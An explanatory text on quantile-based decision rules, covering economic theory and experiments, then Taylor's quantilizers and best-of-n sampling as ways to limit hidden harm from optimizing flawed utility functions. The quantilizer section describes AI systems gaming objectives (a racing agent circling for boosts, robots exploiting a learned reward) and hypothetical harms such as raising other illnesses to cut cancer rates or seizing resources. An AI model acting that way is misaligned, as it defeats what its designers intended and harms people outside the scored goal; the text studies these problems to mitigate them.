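A person can also keep the best of several results instead of their sum, as in Manski's search problem. If draws are uniform between 0 and 1 and cost 0.05 each, the τ-quantile of the best of n draws, after costs, is

τ^(1/n) − 0.05n.

This is the earlier example of offers between 0 and 100, expressed in smaller units. The median maximizer again takes three draws, and a chooser with τ = 0.1 takes six.

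| Draws | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.450 | **0.850** | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.216 | 0.607 | 0.849 | 0.567 |
| 3 | 0.314 | **0.644** | 0.815 | **0.600** |
| 4 | 0.362 | 0.641 | 0.774 | **0.600** |
| 5 | 0.3810 | 0.621 | 0.729 | 0.583 |
| 6 | **0.3813** | 0.591 | 0.683 | 0.557 |
| 7 | 0.370 | 0.556 | 0.635 | 0.525 |

The cautious chooser pays for extra draws to protect against a run of poor ones. The chooser with τ = 0.9 already expects a good draw, so it pays for only one.

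Manski also allows the chooser to make no draws, which gives a certain payoff of 0. At τ = 0.01 the best choice is seven draws, but at τ = 0.0005 it is none, because the τ-quantile of the payoff is then below 0 for any positive number of draws. More caution therefore leads to more search only up to a point, beyond which the certain cost of searching exceeds the gain at that quantile.

### Many small risks

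Suppose a person faces 100 independent risks, each a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000. A precaution against any one of them costs 1. Someone who maximizes expected money takes every precaution, since each saves 10 on average.

Suppose there are 100 independent risks, each with a 1 percent chance of harm, and a precaution against each one costs 1. A median maximizer who considers the risks one at a time takes no precautions, because the median result without one is no harm and no cost, which is better than paying 1. But the chance of at least one harm is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Any τ-quantile maximizer who decides case by case makes the same mistake when each risk has a probability below τ, however many risks there are.

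The median maximizer chooses differently if it compares whole policies. With no precautions, the median number of harms is one, for a loss of 1,000. With all 100 precautions, the loss is 100. The best policy takes 32 precautions and skips 68. The chance of no harm is then 0.99⁶⁸, or 50.5 percent, so the median loss is only the 32 spent on precautions, but there is a 49.5 percent chance of at least one harm. With τ = 0.1, the best policy skips only ten precautions, which leaves a 9.6 percent chance of harm.

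Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *Median utility rather than mean?* (2015) illustrates this with seatbelts. A median maximizer who considers only seatbelts never wears one if the lifetime risk of a car-accident death that a seatbelt would prevent is below 50 percent. Armstrong proposes choosing one policy for all of life's decisions, including whether to look before crossing the street. The median maximizer then takes precautions against more of the small risks, but still accepts a chance of death just under 50 percent.

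Armstrong argues that maximizing the median and maximizing the mean lead to more similar choices as decisions accumulate. The mean and median of a distribution differ by at most one standard deviation, and the total of many independent decisions usually has a small spread relative to its mean. For example, a median maximizer refuses to pay 0.30 for a 0.4 chance of winning 1, but accepts a package of 100 such bets, because the package costs 30 and has a median of 40 wins. In the example with precautions, the best policy still skips only 68 precautions if there are 10,000 risks instead of 100.

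This argument works for many risks of similar size, but a single large risk does not average out. Suppose a homeowner has a 1 percent chance of a fire that costs 300,000, while all other gains and losses together are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10,000. The fire risk reduces average wealth by 3,000 but median wealth by only about 127, so a median maximizer would pay at most about 127 for full insurance. Choosing one policy for a whole lifetime doesn't change this, because the calculation already includes all other gains and losses.

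One commenter on the post, Lumifer, described a policy whose possible outcomes are one pony, two ponies, or the conversion of the universe into paperclips. The median outcome is one pony. Another commenter, AlexMennen, questioned whether Armstrong could defend the median both for being close to the mean in realistic cases and for disagreeing with it in extreme ones. The post's answer is that the rules agree on common choices and differ on rare or extreme ones.

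Armstrong considers that difference an advantage in "Pascal's mugging", where a stranger asks for a small payment and promises an enormous reward, but is almost certainly lying. An expected utility maximizer can favor paying if the promised reward is large enough, while a median maximizer refuses. But the median maximizer would pay if it faced enough independent muggings, and *Median utility rather than mean?* accepts this as the right result.

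Repetition also affects the price of the earlier game with an infinite expected payoff but a median payoff of 2. *The median-based resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* uses the median to value this game, including when people play it repeatedly. The median total for two games is 6, or 3 per game, so no single price per game suits a median maximizer.

Pruss (2022) proposes a compromise between quantiles and averages. The chooser picks an upper and a lower cut-off beyond which outcomes are very unlikely, replaces any utility beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself, and averages the results. The cut-offs are in effect quantiles, and if both are set at the median, the rule becomes median maximization.

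Pruss offers this to answer the objection that small probabilities add up in the long run. If each cut-off leaves out 5 percent of the probability, a chooser who considers the 100 risks one at a time ignores them all. A chooser who applies the rule to the whole policy skips only five precautions, which leaves a 4.9 percent chance of harm. Pruss calls the threshold mysterious, and it still needs a justification.

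### Plans that change halfway

Choosing a policy works only if the person sticks to it. Suppose a median maximizer plans to skip the first 68 precautions and take the last 32. If no harm has occurred by then, skipping the remaining 32 carries a 27.5 percent chance of harm. The median result is still no harm, so the person skips them too, and the chance of harm as judged from the start returns to 63 percent. Taking the 32 precautions first would avoid this problem, but not every plan can be reordered.

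The underlying difficulty is that quantiles cannot be calculated in stages as averages can. The bet from the discussion of independence pays 20 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, so its average is 12. If there is only a 0.8 chance of getting to play, the average is 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, the same as the average calculated directly from the final results. The bet's median is 20, and a 0.8 chance of 20 also has a median of 20, but the median of the final results is 0 because the chance of winning 20 is only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

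Suppose a median maximizer must choose between this bet and a sure 10, with a 0.2 chance that whichever option they choose will pay nothing. They therefore plan to take the 10. But if they find out before choosing that the 0.2 risk did not occur, they switch to the bet.

De Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, avoid such reversals by working backward. At each date, the chooser adds the utility of the present to the discounted quantile of the next date's value. For a person deciding how much to consume and how much to invest, de Castro, Galvao and Nunes write this as

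v(x, z) = max { U(xz − y) + β Q_τ[v(y, z′) | z] }, over y between 0 and xz.

Here x is the amount invested last period and z is the factor by which it has grown. The person invests y and consumes the rest, and y will then grow by an unknown factor z′. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of the future. The standard model uses an average instead of Q_τ.

De Castro and Galvao prove that this rule is dynamically consistent, meaning a plan that is best today is still best when the time comes to carry it out. They also prove that the equation has exactly one solution for v, even when there is no final period. In the earlier example, the chooser values the bet at 20 both before and after the 0.2 risk is settled, and chooses it both times.

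Under the recursive rule, however, the chooser no longer maximizes a quantile of the final result, and takes a bet with a lower overall median than the 10. The rule also brings back the original problem with the 100 small risks. A median maximizer who works backward gives each 1 percent risk no weight when it comes up, so they skip every precaution and consistently accept the 63 percent chance of harm.

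The rule also becomes less independent of the utility scale. The chooser adds utilities from different dates, so the sizes of the gaps between them matter again. De Castro and Galvao acknowledge that this may seem at odds with an ordinal rule, and derive the addition from a separate condition of monotonicity over time.

In this model, caution about risk depends only on τ, and willingness to shift consumption between dates depends only on the curvature of U. Standard expected utility ties these two attitudes together. If growth factors are independent over time, the person invests as if the next one were certain to equal its τ-quantile.

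For example, suppose someone divides 100 between two periods without discounting, and savings grow by an uncertain factor with a 0.1-quantile of 0.81 and a 0.9-quantile of 1.21. If the person is fairly unwilling to shift consumption between periods (an elasticity of 0.5), a cautious chooser with τ = 0.1 saves 52.6 and a bold one with τ = 0.9 saves 47.6. If the person is more willing (an elasticity of 2), the cautious chooser saves 44.8 and the bold one 54.8. Whether more caution raises or lowers saving therefore depends on the elasticity.

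Working backward also has a computational use. Methods that train a decision policy to improve the average of its worst outcomes make little use of the runs that went well. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a quantile term that can be optimized step by step, so the training can learn from every run.

The 2025 paper by de Castro, Galvao and Nunes extends the theory to more realistic decisions, in which chance as well as the chooser's decision can affect the next state, such as next year's wealth. In the earlier version, the decision alone determined the next state. The paper also allows choices and shocks to be either finite in number or continuous. The extension required new proofs because a quantile can jump when probabilities change slightly. The paper also gives exact formulas for consumption and saving in a model with one asset.

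Its other application is a job-search model in which a worker decides which wages to accept and may later lose the job. Suppose the chance of losing it is 2 percent a month. A worker with τ = 0.5 ignores this risk every month, even though the chance of losing the job within three years is 52 percent.

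## Whether people choose by quantiles

De Castro and colleagues ran an experiment in early 2020 to find out how many people behave like quantile maximizers. The participants, 61 undergraduates at the University of Arizona, first chose between lotteries themselves and then picked rules for a computer to follow on their behalf.

### Identifying τ from choices between lotteries

Each student made 242 choices between a safer lottery, which paid $6 or $10, and a riskier one, which paid $2 or $16 in half of the choices and $2 or $24 in the other half. Within each half, each lottery's chance of its lower payoff ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and pairing every value for one lottery with every value for the other gave 121 choices. The students knew that one randomly selected decision would determine their earnings, which averaged $16.60, including a $5 fee for showing up.

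The changing odds identify τ. The riskier lottery's τ-quantile is $2 if its chance of paying $2 is at least τ, and the top prize otherwise. The safer lottery's quantile, $6 or $10, always lies between those two amounts. A quantile maximizer therefore takes the riskier lottery exactly when its chance of paying $2 is below τ. Someone who accepts a 30 percent chance of $2 but refuses a 40 percent chance has a τ above 0.3 and no higher than 0.4.

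The safer lottery's odds don't affect this choice, but they do matter to someone who maximizes expected utility. With a top prize of $16, a person who maximizes average earnings accepts up to a 40 percent chance of $2 if the alternative is a sure $10, and up to a 70 percent chance if it is a sure $6.

Real choices are less consistent than this. De Castro and colleagues therefore assumed that people usually take the lottery with the higher quantile but make more mistakes when the two quantiles are close. For each student, they looked for the τ that made the student's choices most likely. They fitted expected utility in the same way, with utility equal to the payoff raised to a power that they estimated. A power below 1 makes the utility function concave.

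The students' estimated τ averaged 0.42, and about 80 percent of them had a τ between 0.3 and 0.6. The average was 0.38 for women and 0.45 for men. Under expected utility, the average power was 0.87, and women again appeared more cautious than men.

Treating all the choices as one person's gives an estimated τ of 0.35, with a standard error of 0.01. That standard error overstates the precision, because the odds changed in steps of 0.1. Every τ above 0.3 and up to 0.4 predicts the same choices, so 0.35 fits the data no better than 0.31 or 0.39.

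### How many students fit each rule

De Castro and colleagues classified each student by which of the two fitted models predicted more of that student's choices correctly. The quantile model did so for 19 students and expected utility for 40, with two ties.

Each model gives a probability that the student takes the riskier lottery, and in these counts a probability above 0.5 is a prediction that they will. The quantile group grows to 21 with a cut-off of 0.4 and to 25 with a cut-off of 0.6. But the quantile model's probabilities are all below 0.12 or above 0.95, so moving the cut-off changes only the expected utility model's predictions. The count at 0.5 is the fairest, since each model then predicts that the student takes the lottery it ranks higher.

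On average, the two models' success rates differed by less than one percentage point, partly because the rules often agree. A median maximizer and someone who maximizes the average square root of earnings would make the same choice in 218 of the 242 decisions, so a student's classification can depend on a few choices.

Students of business or economics were less likely to fit the quantile model, possibly because they had learned to calculate averages in class. The experiment did not test this explanation.

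### Raising the top prize from $16 to $24

The two halves of the experiment differ only in the riskier lottery's top prize. Raising that prize cannot change a quantile maximizer's choice, because even the lower prize, $16, is more than the safer lottery ever pays. But someone who maximizes expected utility with a fixed utility function should take the riskier lottery more often when the prize is higher.

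| Rule | Riskier choices out of 121, top prize $16 | Top prize $24 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average earnings | 68 | 85 |
| Highest average square root of earnings | 56 | 72 |
| Highest median (τ = 0.5) | 55 | 55 |
| Highest τ-quantile with τ = 0.35 | 44 | 44 |

The students did take the riskier lottery more often when it could pay $24, so they were not all quantile maximizers. But the increase was smaller than a fixed utility function implies. To fit the choices, the average power had to fall from 0.96 to 0.77 for women and from 1.04 to 0.86 for men. The average τ stayed at 0.38 for women and rose only from 0.44 to 0.46 for men.

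The drop in the power could mean that people become more cautious as the stakes rise, which earlier experiments also found. De Castro and colleagues point out that the drop would also occur if some students ignored the size of the top prize, because refusing a chance of $24 looks more cautious than refusing the same chance of $16. A mix of quantile maximizers and expected-utility maximizers would produce this pattern.

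### Picking a rule for the computer

In the second part, the students picked one of six rules in each of eight periods, and the computer used it to make 121 choices for them. The payoffs changed each period. One rule maximized average earnings, another the average of their square root, and a third the average of their square. The other three maximized the amount that the student had at least a 25, 50 or 75 percent chance of earning, which corresponds to a τ just above 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

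This method requires no assumptions about mistakes. Depending on the period, between 38 and 56 percent of the students picked a quantile rule. The two most popular rules overall were the highest average and the highest median. But half of the rules offered were quantile rules, so students who picked at random would produce similar percentages.

The consistency of each student's choices is better evidence. Ten students chose quantile rules in at least seven of the eight periods, and 12 chose expected-utility rules that often. Random picking would put only about two students in each group. The rules appeared in a new order each period, so these students were not just clicking on the same row. If the standard is lowered to at least five periods, the quantile group has 19 students and the expected-utility group has 29, but random picking would put about 22 in each.

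In the working paper, de Castro and colleagues conclude that the quantile model does better for 30 to 50 percent of people, depending on the measure. The version that *Games and Economic Behavior* published in March 2022 raises this to 32 to 55 percent, again depending on the measure. The high end needs some caution because, in the working paper, at most 27 of the 61 students (44 percent) fall in the quantile group when all students are counted. The share reaches 50 percent only in single periods or when the count excludes students who switched between the two kinds of rule.

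### What the lotteries cannot distinguish

The quantile model can fit a student's choices better than expected utility does even if the student is not a quantile maximizer. The experiment tested only one family of utility functions, and de Castro and colleagues accept that a more flexible one might fit better. They argue that the quantile model should then get an extra parameter too, such as a τ that varies with the stakes.

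The study did not test prospect theory or rank-dependent utility. A flexible enough version of rank-dependent utility would fit the choices at least as well as either rule, since both rules are special cases of it. Learning whether the students' probability weights jump at a single level or rise smoothly would be more informative than comparing fit.

Lotteries with only two payoffs also make it hard to tell the quantile rule from a simple shortcut. A student who wanted to get through 242 choices quickly could look only at the riskier lottery's chance of the top prize and choose that lottery if the chance was high enough. That student would make the same choices as a quantile maximizer. With three or more payoffs, a quantile maximizer may have to add up several probabilities, and the shortcut could lead to different choices.

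The stakes were also small, with no payoff above $28.75. De Castro and colleagues do not expect many people to keep the same τ if the top prize is $1 million, although they note that estimates of expected utility also change with the stakes.

### Dividing money between two assets

Investment decisions are a clearer test, because a quantile maximizer does not mix a risky asset with a safe one. *Experiments on portfolio selection* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 71 students divided 100 tokens between two assets in each of 90 tasks. Most of the assets had payoffs spread evenly over a range, such as $0 to $20. In 21 tasks, one asset paid a fixed amount.

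The tasks with a fixed payoff show how the design identifies τ. The τ-quantile of a payoff spread evenly between $0 and $20 is 20τ dollars. A quantile maximizer therefore puts every token on the risky asset if τ is above 0.1 when the other asset pays a sure $2, or above 0.4 when it pays a sure $8. To estimate a student's τ, the researchers compared the quantile of each portfolio the student chose with the highest quantile available, and chose the τ that minimized the total squared gap. The average estimate was 0.32.

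The competing model was mean-variance utility, which scores a portfolio by its average payoff minus a penalty proportional to its variance. It was used as a stand-in for expected utility, which it matches when payoffs are normally distributed and the utility function has a particular form. The payoffs in this experiment were not normally distributed.

Mean-variance utility predicted most students' choices better than the quantile model did. But when de Castro and colleagues compared the models task by task, the quantile model did better in many tasks. It did well when one asset was obviously better, such as when one ranged from $0 to $20 and the other from $0 to $2. When the ranges were $0 to $20 and $0 to $16, students spread their tokens more, as mean-variance utility predicts. The researchers suggest that people diversify when they find the assets hard to compare.

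The quantile model's success in the obvious cases is not very strong evidence for it, because most theories would favor the better asset. Mean-variance utility is an exception, since it penalizes a wider range even when the extra payoffs are all higher. Under its formula, someone with the average estimated penalty would put about 93 percent of their tokens on the asset that pays $0 to $2.

The results with fixed payoffs were mixed. When the safe asset paid $2, most students put some tokens on it, but less than a quarter of their total, which is close to the quantile model's prediction of none. As the safe payoff rose, the students gradually put more tokens on the safe asset. Differences in τ between students could explain a gradual rise in the average, but not why individual students split their tokens.

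### Estimates from household and central bank data

Outside the laboratory, researchers do not know the odds that people think they face, so they have to infer τ from a model of the whole decision. Liu and colleagues do this for US households, using the recursive version of the rule, which values the future by a quantile at each date. In this model, a household that saves a little more gives up some utility now for an uncertain gain later. Let c be consumption now, c′ consumption in the next period, R the factor by which an asset grows, β the discount factor and 1/γ the willingness to shift consumption between periods. The household's best plan then satisfies

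Q_τ[ β (c′/c)^(−γ) R ] = 1

for every asset it holds.

The expression in the brackets is the later gain from saving divided by the present loss. It is below 1 when the extra saving turns out not to be worthwhile, so τ is the probability of this. One asset is not enough to estimate τ, because changing β changes how often the expression falls below 1, so many combinations of β and τ would fit. With two assets, the same β, γ and τ must satisfy both assets' equations.

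The data cover 525 households from 2005 to 2009 and come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey. The two assets are a household's financial assets and its total assets, which also include property and cars. Liu and colleagues estimate a τ of 0.402, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.342 to 0.463.

This is close to the laboratory estimates, but there are several reasons to doubt it. The two assets overlap, because total assets include financial assets. The study also measures returns by the growth of a household's holdings, so new savings count as returns. The model requires β to be below 1, but the estimate is 1.197, with a confidence interval from 1.050 to 1.345. The study does not test whether expected utility would fit the same data better.

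Montes-Rojas and colleagues estimate the Federal Reserve's τ for each quarter. They first use past data to estimate how inflation and output move with the interest rate and how large the unexplained shocks are. They then calculate the best interest rate for each τ from 0.01 to 0.99 and choose the τ whose rate is closest to the actual one. They call quarters with a high τ "dovish". The estimated τ falls in some periods when the Fed was fighting inflation, including the early 1980s. The pattern stays much the same when they halve or double the weight on output.

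This method finds a closest τ for every quarter no matter what the Fed does, so it cannot show whether the Fed maximizes a quantile. A change in τ could also reflect something missing from the model. In the estimated equations, for example, higher inflation follows higher interest rates, although the Fed raises rates to lower inflation. Montes-Rojas and colleagues attribute this to the Fed raising rates when it expects inflation, and they do not interpret the relationship as causal. But they use the same equations to calculate the best interest rate for each τ, so the estimates of τ are only as reliable as those equations.

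## How a quantilizer selects from a base distribution and limits harm

A quantile maximizer addresses only the outcomes it evaluates, while a quantilizer is meant to limit harm that its utility function leaves out.

### Utility functions that leave something out

People who give an AI system a goal rarely specify everything they care about. The omissions may do little damage while the system takes ordinary actions. For example, most ordinary ways of making money on the stock market do not crash the market. But a maximizer looks for the highest-scoring action, and the more actions it can search, the more likely it is to find one that scores well by sacrificing something the utility function omits.

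Carey lists several examples from AI research. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a system that was supposed to race scored more by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly. Simulated creatures that evolved to walk fast did so by growing long legs and falling over.

The problem also arises when a system learns its goal from people instead of from a programmer. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied simulated robots that search for the movements with the highest score under a learned model of human preferences. Searching harder reduced performance on the true task by up to 76 percent, even though the model predicted preferences with an accuracy of 0.75 to 0.97 on comparisons outside its training data. In a drawer-opening task with human labels, the robot failed in all 20 runs, while the imitation policy from which the search started had succeeded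 in 10 out of 10.

A score can be accurate for typical actions but badly wrong for the ones a search picks out. Taylor addressed this by keeping the score but limiting how far the system can move away from typical actions.

### The selection procedure

A quantilizer with fraction q chooses in four steps.

1. Take a base distribution over the actions.
2. Work out each action's expected utility and sort the actions from best to worst.
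3. Go down the list, adding up the base probabilities, and stop when the total reaches q.
4. Draw one action at random from this top part, in proportion to the base probabilities.

The table applies these steps to the menu, with a base probability of 0.2 for each action and utility equal to money.

| q | Chance of each action | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 for each of the five | 4.79 |
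| 0.6 | 1/3 each for A, B and C | 5.82 |
| 0.4 | 1/2 each for B and C | 6.23 |
| 0.2 | 1 for C | 6.85 |

The total can reach q partway through an action's probability. With q = 0.5, C and B together contribute 0.4, so only half of A's 0.2 is included. Dividing each included amount by 0.5 gives chances of 0.4 for C, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for A, and an expected utility of 5.98.

To write this as a formula, let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and let p(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The threshold M is the lowest expected utility such that actions scoring above it have a total base probability of at most q. Then

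p(a) = γ(a)/q if a scores above M, and p(a) = 0 if a scores below M.

The remaining probability goes to the action at the threshold. If several actions tie there, Carey orders them arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. The tied actions have the same expected utility, so the tie-breaking method doesn't affect the quantilizer's average score.

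The fraction q is a share of the probability, not of the number of actions, so the base distribution strongly affects the result. Suppose a cautious person would take A with probability 0.5, D with 0.3, B with 0.15, C with 0.04 and E with 0.01. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 then takes C with probability 0.2, B with 0.75 and A with 0.05. With equal base probabilities, the same q always led to C.

Quantilization also works when the doubtful part is a prediction rather than a goal. Carey notes that Mishra and colleagues arrived at it independently in 2017 as a planning method. They scored a policy by its predicted performance under a learned model of the world, which can also be wrong.

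### The limit on expected harm

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution:

p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

The quantilizer chooses each action above the threshold with probability γ(a)/q and never chooses an action below it. The action at the threshold gets the remaining probability, which is at most γ(a)/q.

Now suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative. If an action's harm is uncertain, c(a) is its average. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

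Σ p(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected hidden cost. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer causes at most ten times as much hidden harm on average as the base distribution, because at worst all the harm lies in the top tenth of the distribution, and the quantilizer always draws from that tenth. With q = 0.01, the limit is 100 times as much.

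The proof uses no information about which actions are harmful, so the limit holds for every non-negative cost, including harms that nobody has thought of. The limit applies only to a single decision.

If C causes 50 units of hidden harm and the other actions cause none, the expected hidden harm under the base distribution is 0.2 × 50 = 10, because each action has a base probability of 0.2.

| q | Chance of C | Expected hidden cost | Limit (10/q) | Expected utility minus hidden cost |
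|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | −5.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.333 | 16.7 | 16.7 | −10.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 | −18.78 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 50 | 50 | −43.15 |

The expected cost reaches the limit in every row because the only harmful action also has the highest score. If E had the cost of 50 instead, the expected cost would fall from 10 at q = 1 to 0 at q = 0.6, because the quantilizer drops E first.

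The table also shows that the limit is relative to the base distribution's expected cost. That cost, 10, already exceeds everything the base distribution gains, and a quantilizer guarantees only that it will be multiplied by at most 1/q. A quantilizer is most useful when the base distribution very rarely takes harmful actions.

Suppose the menu has a sixth action, X, which exploits a gap in the utility function. X has an expected utility of 100 and a hidden harm of 100,000, but its base probability is one in a million. The other five actions share the remaining probability equally. The base distribution's expected hidden harm is then 0.1.

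| Chooser | Expected utility | Expected hidden cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 4.79 | 0.1 | 4.69 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 6.23 | 0.25 | 5.98 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 6.85 | 0.5 | 6.35 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 6.86 | 10 | −3.14 |
| Maximizer | 100 | 100,000 | −99,900 |

The maximizer always takes X. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 takes it once in 200,000 decisions and gets nearly all the benefit available from ordinary actions. Lowering q to 0.01 adds almost nothing to expected utility but makes X 20 times as likely.

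MIRI applies the same reasoning to a system tasked with curing cancer. The system could reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of another terminal illness, which might score well if the designers forgot to rule it out. People would almost never do this, so a base distribution modeled on them gives it a tiny probability, and the quantilizer can raise that probability by at most a factor of 1/q. MIRI also gives the example of seizing control of resources.

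Satisficing, an older idea, means accepting any action whose expected utility is high enough. One objection is that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since building a second AI system is also an action and a maximizer would certainly meet the standard. A satisficer that needs an expected utility of at least 6 could also take X every time. A quantilizer must stay close to the base distribution, so if actions that hand decisions over to a maximizer are rare in that distribution, the quantilizer rarely takes them either.

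### Choosing q

The right q depends on how much hidden harm the base distribution does. Suppose someone is confident that its expected hidden cost is at most k. The expected true value of the quantilizer's choice, meaning its utility minus its hidden cost, is then at least

(average expected utility of the top fraction q) − k/q.

This is a special case of a guarantee that Carey states and credits to Taylor. For the five-action menu with equal base probabilities, q = 0.2 gives the best guarantee if k is at most 0.25. The best q rises to 0.4 once k passes 0.25, to 0.6 once it passes 0.49, to 0.8 once it passes 0.79, and to 1, which copies the base distribution, once it passes 2.79. If k is 10, as when C has a cost of 50, even that guarantee is negative, so doing nothing would be better if it is worth 0.

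Lowering q below 0.2 never improves the guarantee on this menu. At q = 0.2 the quantilizer already chooses C every time, so a lower q adds no utility, while k/q keeps growing.

The same formula applies if the utility function is an estimate of true utility that is sometimes too high, rather than one that leaves something out. The hidden cost of an action is then the amount by which the estimate exceeds the action's true utility, and k is the average overestimate under the base distribution. In a January 2016 post listed on LessWrong, Taylor presents quantilizers as a way to avoid Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it as a target.

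### Why no other rule does better under the same limit

Suppose a chooser's expected hidden cost must be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the non-negative costs are. Taylor's optimality theorem shows that, of all the rules that meet this condition, a quantilizer with fraction q has the highest expected utility.

The proof first derives a cap on each action's probability from the condition on costs. The condition has to hold for every cost function, including, for any action a, the one that assigns a cost of 1 to a and 0 to every other action. Under that function, the chooser's expected cost is p(a) and the base distribution's is γ(a), so p(a) can be at most γ(a)/q. The previous proof showed the converse, that a chooser who stays within all the caps meets the condition for every cost function.

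The quantilizer maximizes expected utility under the caps. It distributes a total probability of 1 by giving the best action as much as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until none is left. Any other allocation gives some probability to an action while a better one is still below its cap, so moving a little of that probability to the better action would raise expected utility. On the menu with q = 0.4, each cap is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so C gets 0.5 and B gets the other 0.5.

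An alternative to quantilizing is to maximize occasionally, say with probability 0.25, and otherwise draw from the base distribution. On the five-action menu, a chooser following this rule takes C with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is twice the base probability, and its expected utility is about 5.3. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 also at most doubles the chance of C, but its expected utility is 5.98 because it drops the worst actions and makes B more likely too. If X is on the menu, the alternative is disastrous because it takes X a quarter of the time, or 250,000 times as often as the base distribution does.

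Carey's proof considers the worst case for any given chooser, in which an opponent decides where the hidden costs go but must keep the base distribution's expected cost at k. The opponent does the most damage by putting all the cost on the action whose probability the chooser has multiplied by the largest factor. The chooser's expected cost is then k times that factor. If the chooser ever takes an action that has zero probability under the base distribution, the opponent can make that action arbitrarily costly without raising k, so the possible harm has no limit.

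This rules out some natural designs, such as scoring each action by a weighted sum of its utility and its similarity to human behavior, then taking the action with the highest total. When there is a continuous range of actions, such as every possible steering angle, each exact action has a base probability of 0. Carey points out that a chooser that settles on one of them therefore has no guarantee. A quantilizer avoids this problem because it chooses at random from a range of actions.

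The theorem depends on the assumption that nothing is known about the hidden costs except their average under the base distribution. Someone who knows that an action is harmful should remove it from the options rather than just make it rare. MIRI also mentions a variant, "targeted-impact" quantilization, that must keep its impact low only within a restricted domain. The hope is to get more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in cost.

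### Downside and upside for a quantilizer

Downside risk and upside chance compare two actions, but a quantilizer is more usefully compared with its own base distribution. The upside is the gain in expected utility from drawing only from the top fraction q of actions. This gain never shrinks as q falls, because a smaller q removes the lowest-scoring actions from the draw. The downside is that expected hidden harm can rise to as much as 1/q times its level under the base distribution. The quantilizer can calculate the gain in advance, but it can only limit the harm relative to that level.

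Neither the quantilizer's selection nor its limit on harm depends on how widely an action's payoffs vary. At q = 0.2, the quantilizer takes the gamble C. If C paid a sure 6.85 instead, the quantilizer's behavior would not change at any q. A quantile maximizer with τ = 0.2 takes A from the original menu but would switch to C if C paid a sure 6.85.

The median payoffs also show that q does not rank quantilizers by their aversion to spread in the way that τ ranks quantile maximizers. These medians account for both the random draw of an action and the action's own uncertain payoff. With equal base probabilities, the median is 3 at q = 1, 5 at q = 0.6, and 1 at both q = 0.4 and q = 0.2, while the average rises steadily from 4.79 to 6.85 as q falls from 1 to 0.2.

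A quantilizer can still be cautious about spread, but only through its utility function. For example, switching to square-root utility makes a quantilizer with q = 0.2 take A instead of C. The function's curve represents someone's attitude to gambles, so q only needs to represent how far they trust the function.

Some recent proposals would make AI systems risk-averse. In a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one proponent describes quantilizers as similar in spirit but notes an important difference. The proposed systems would have concave utility functions, so they would still maximize expected utility. A quantilizer with q below 1 generally does not maximize it, whatever its utility function, because it also draws actions that are not the best.

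### Best-of-n sampling

A quantilizer needs the cutoff for the top fraction q of the base distribution, which is hard to find when there are too many actions to list. A simple approximation is to draw n actions from the base distribution and take the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n sampling, is commonly used to improve the answers of language models. The model writes n responses to the same prompt, a reward function scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) and *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyze the method mathematically.

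Best-of-n sampling has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. It can take an action only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most n times the action's base probability. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than action a, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two actions have the same score, best-of-n takes a with probability

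Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

This is the chance that all n draws score no higher than a, minus the chance that they all score lower. On the five-action menu, best-of-5 picks C with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, B with 0.25, A with 0.07 and D with 0.01, and almost never picks E. Its expected utility is 6.39, compared with 6.85 for the quantilizer with q = 0.2. Both have the same limit on harm, so by the optimality theorem, best-of-n can never have higher expected utility than the quantilizer.

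The difference is easiest to measure when there are so many actions that each is very unlikely. Define an action's rank as the share of the base distribution that scores below it, so that a median action has a rank of 0.5. The ranks of single draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank of t or less with probability tⁿ, which means that best-of-n multiplies the probability of an action with rank t by

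n tⁿ⁻¹.

Best-of-10 multiplies an action's base probability by a factor that rises smoothly with the action's rank, from 0.02 at the median to 3.9 at a rank of 0.9 and close to 10 for the very best actions. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the factor is exactly 10 above a rank of 0.9 and 0 below it. In 35 percent of cases (0.9¹⁰), all ten draws fall outside the top tenth, so best-of-10 takes an action that the quantilizer would never take.

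The average rank under best-of-n is

∫ t × n tⁿ⁻¹ dt = n/(n + 1), with t running from 0 to 1.

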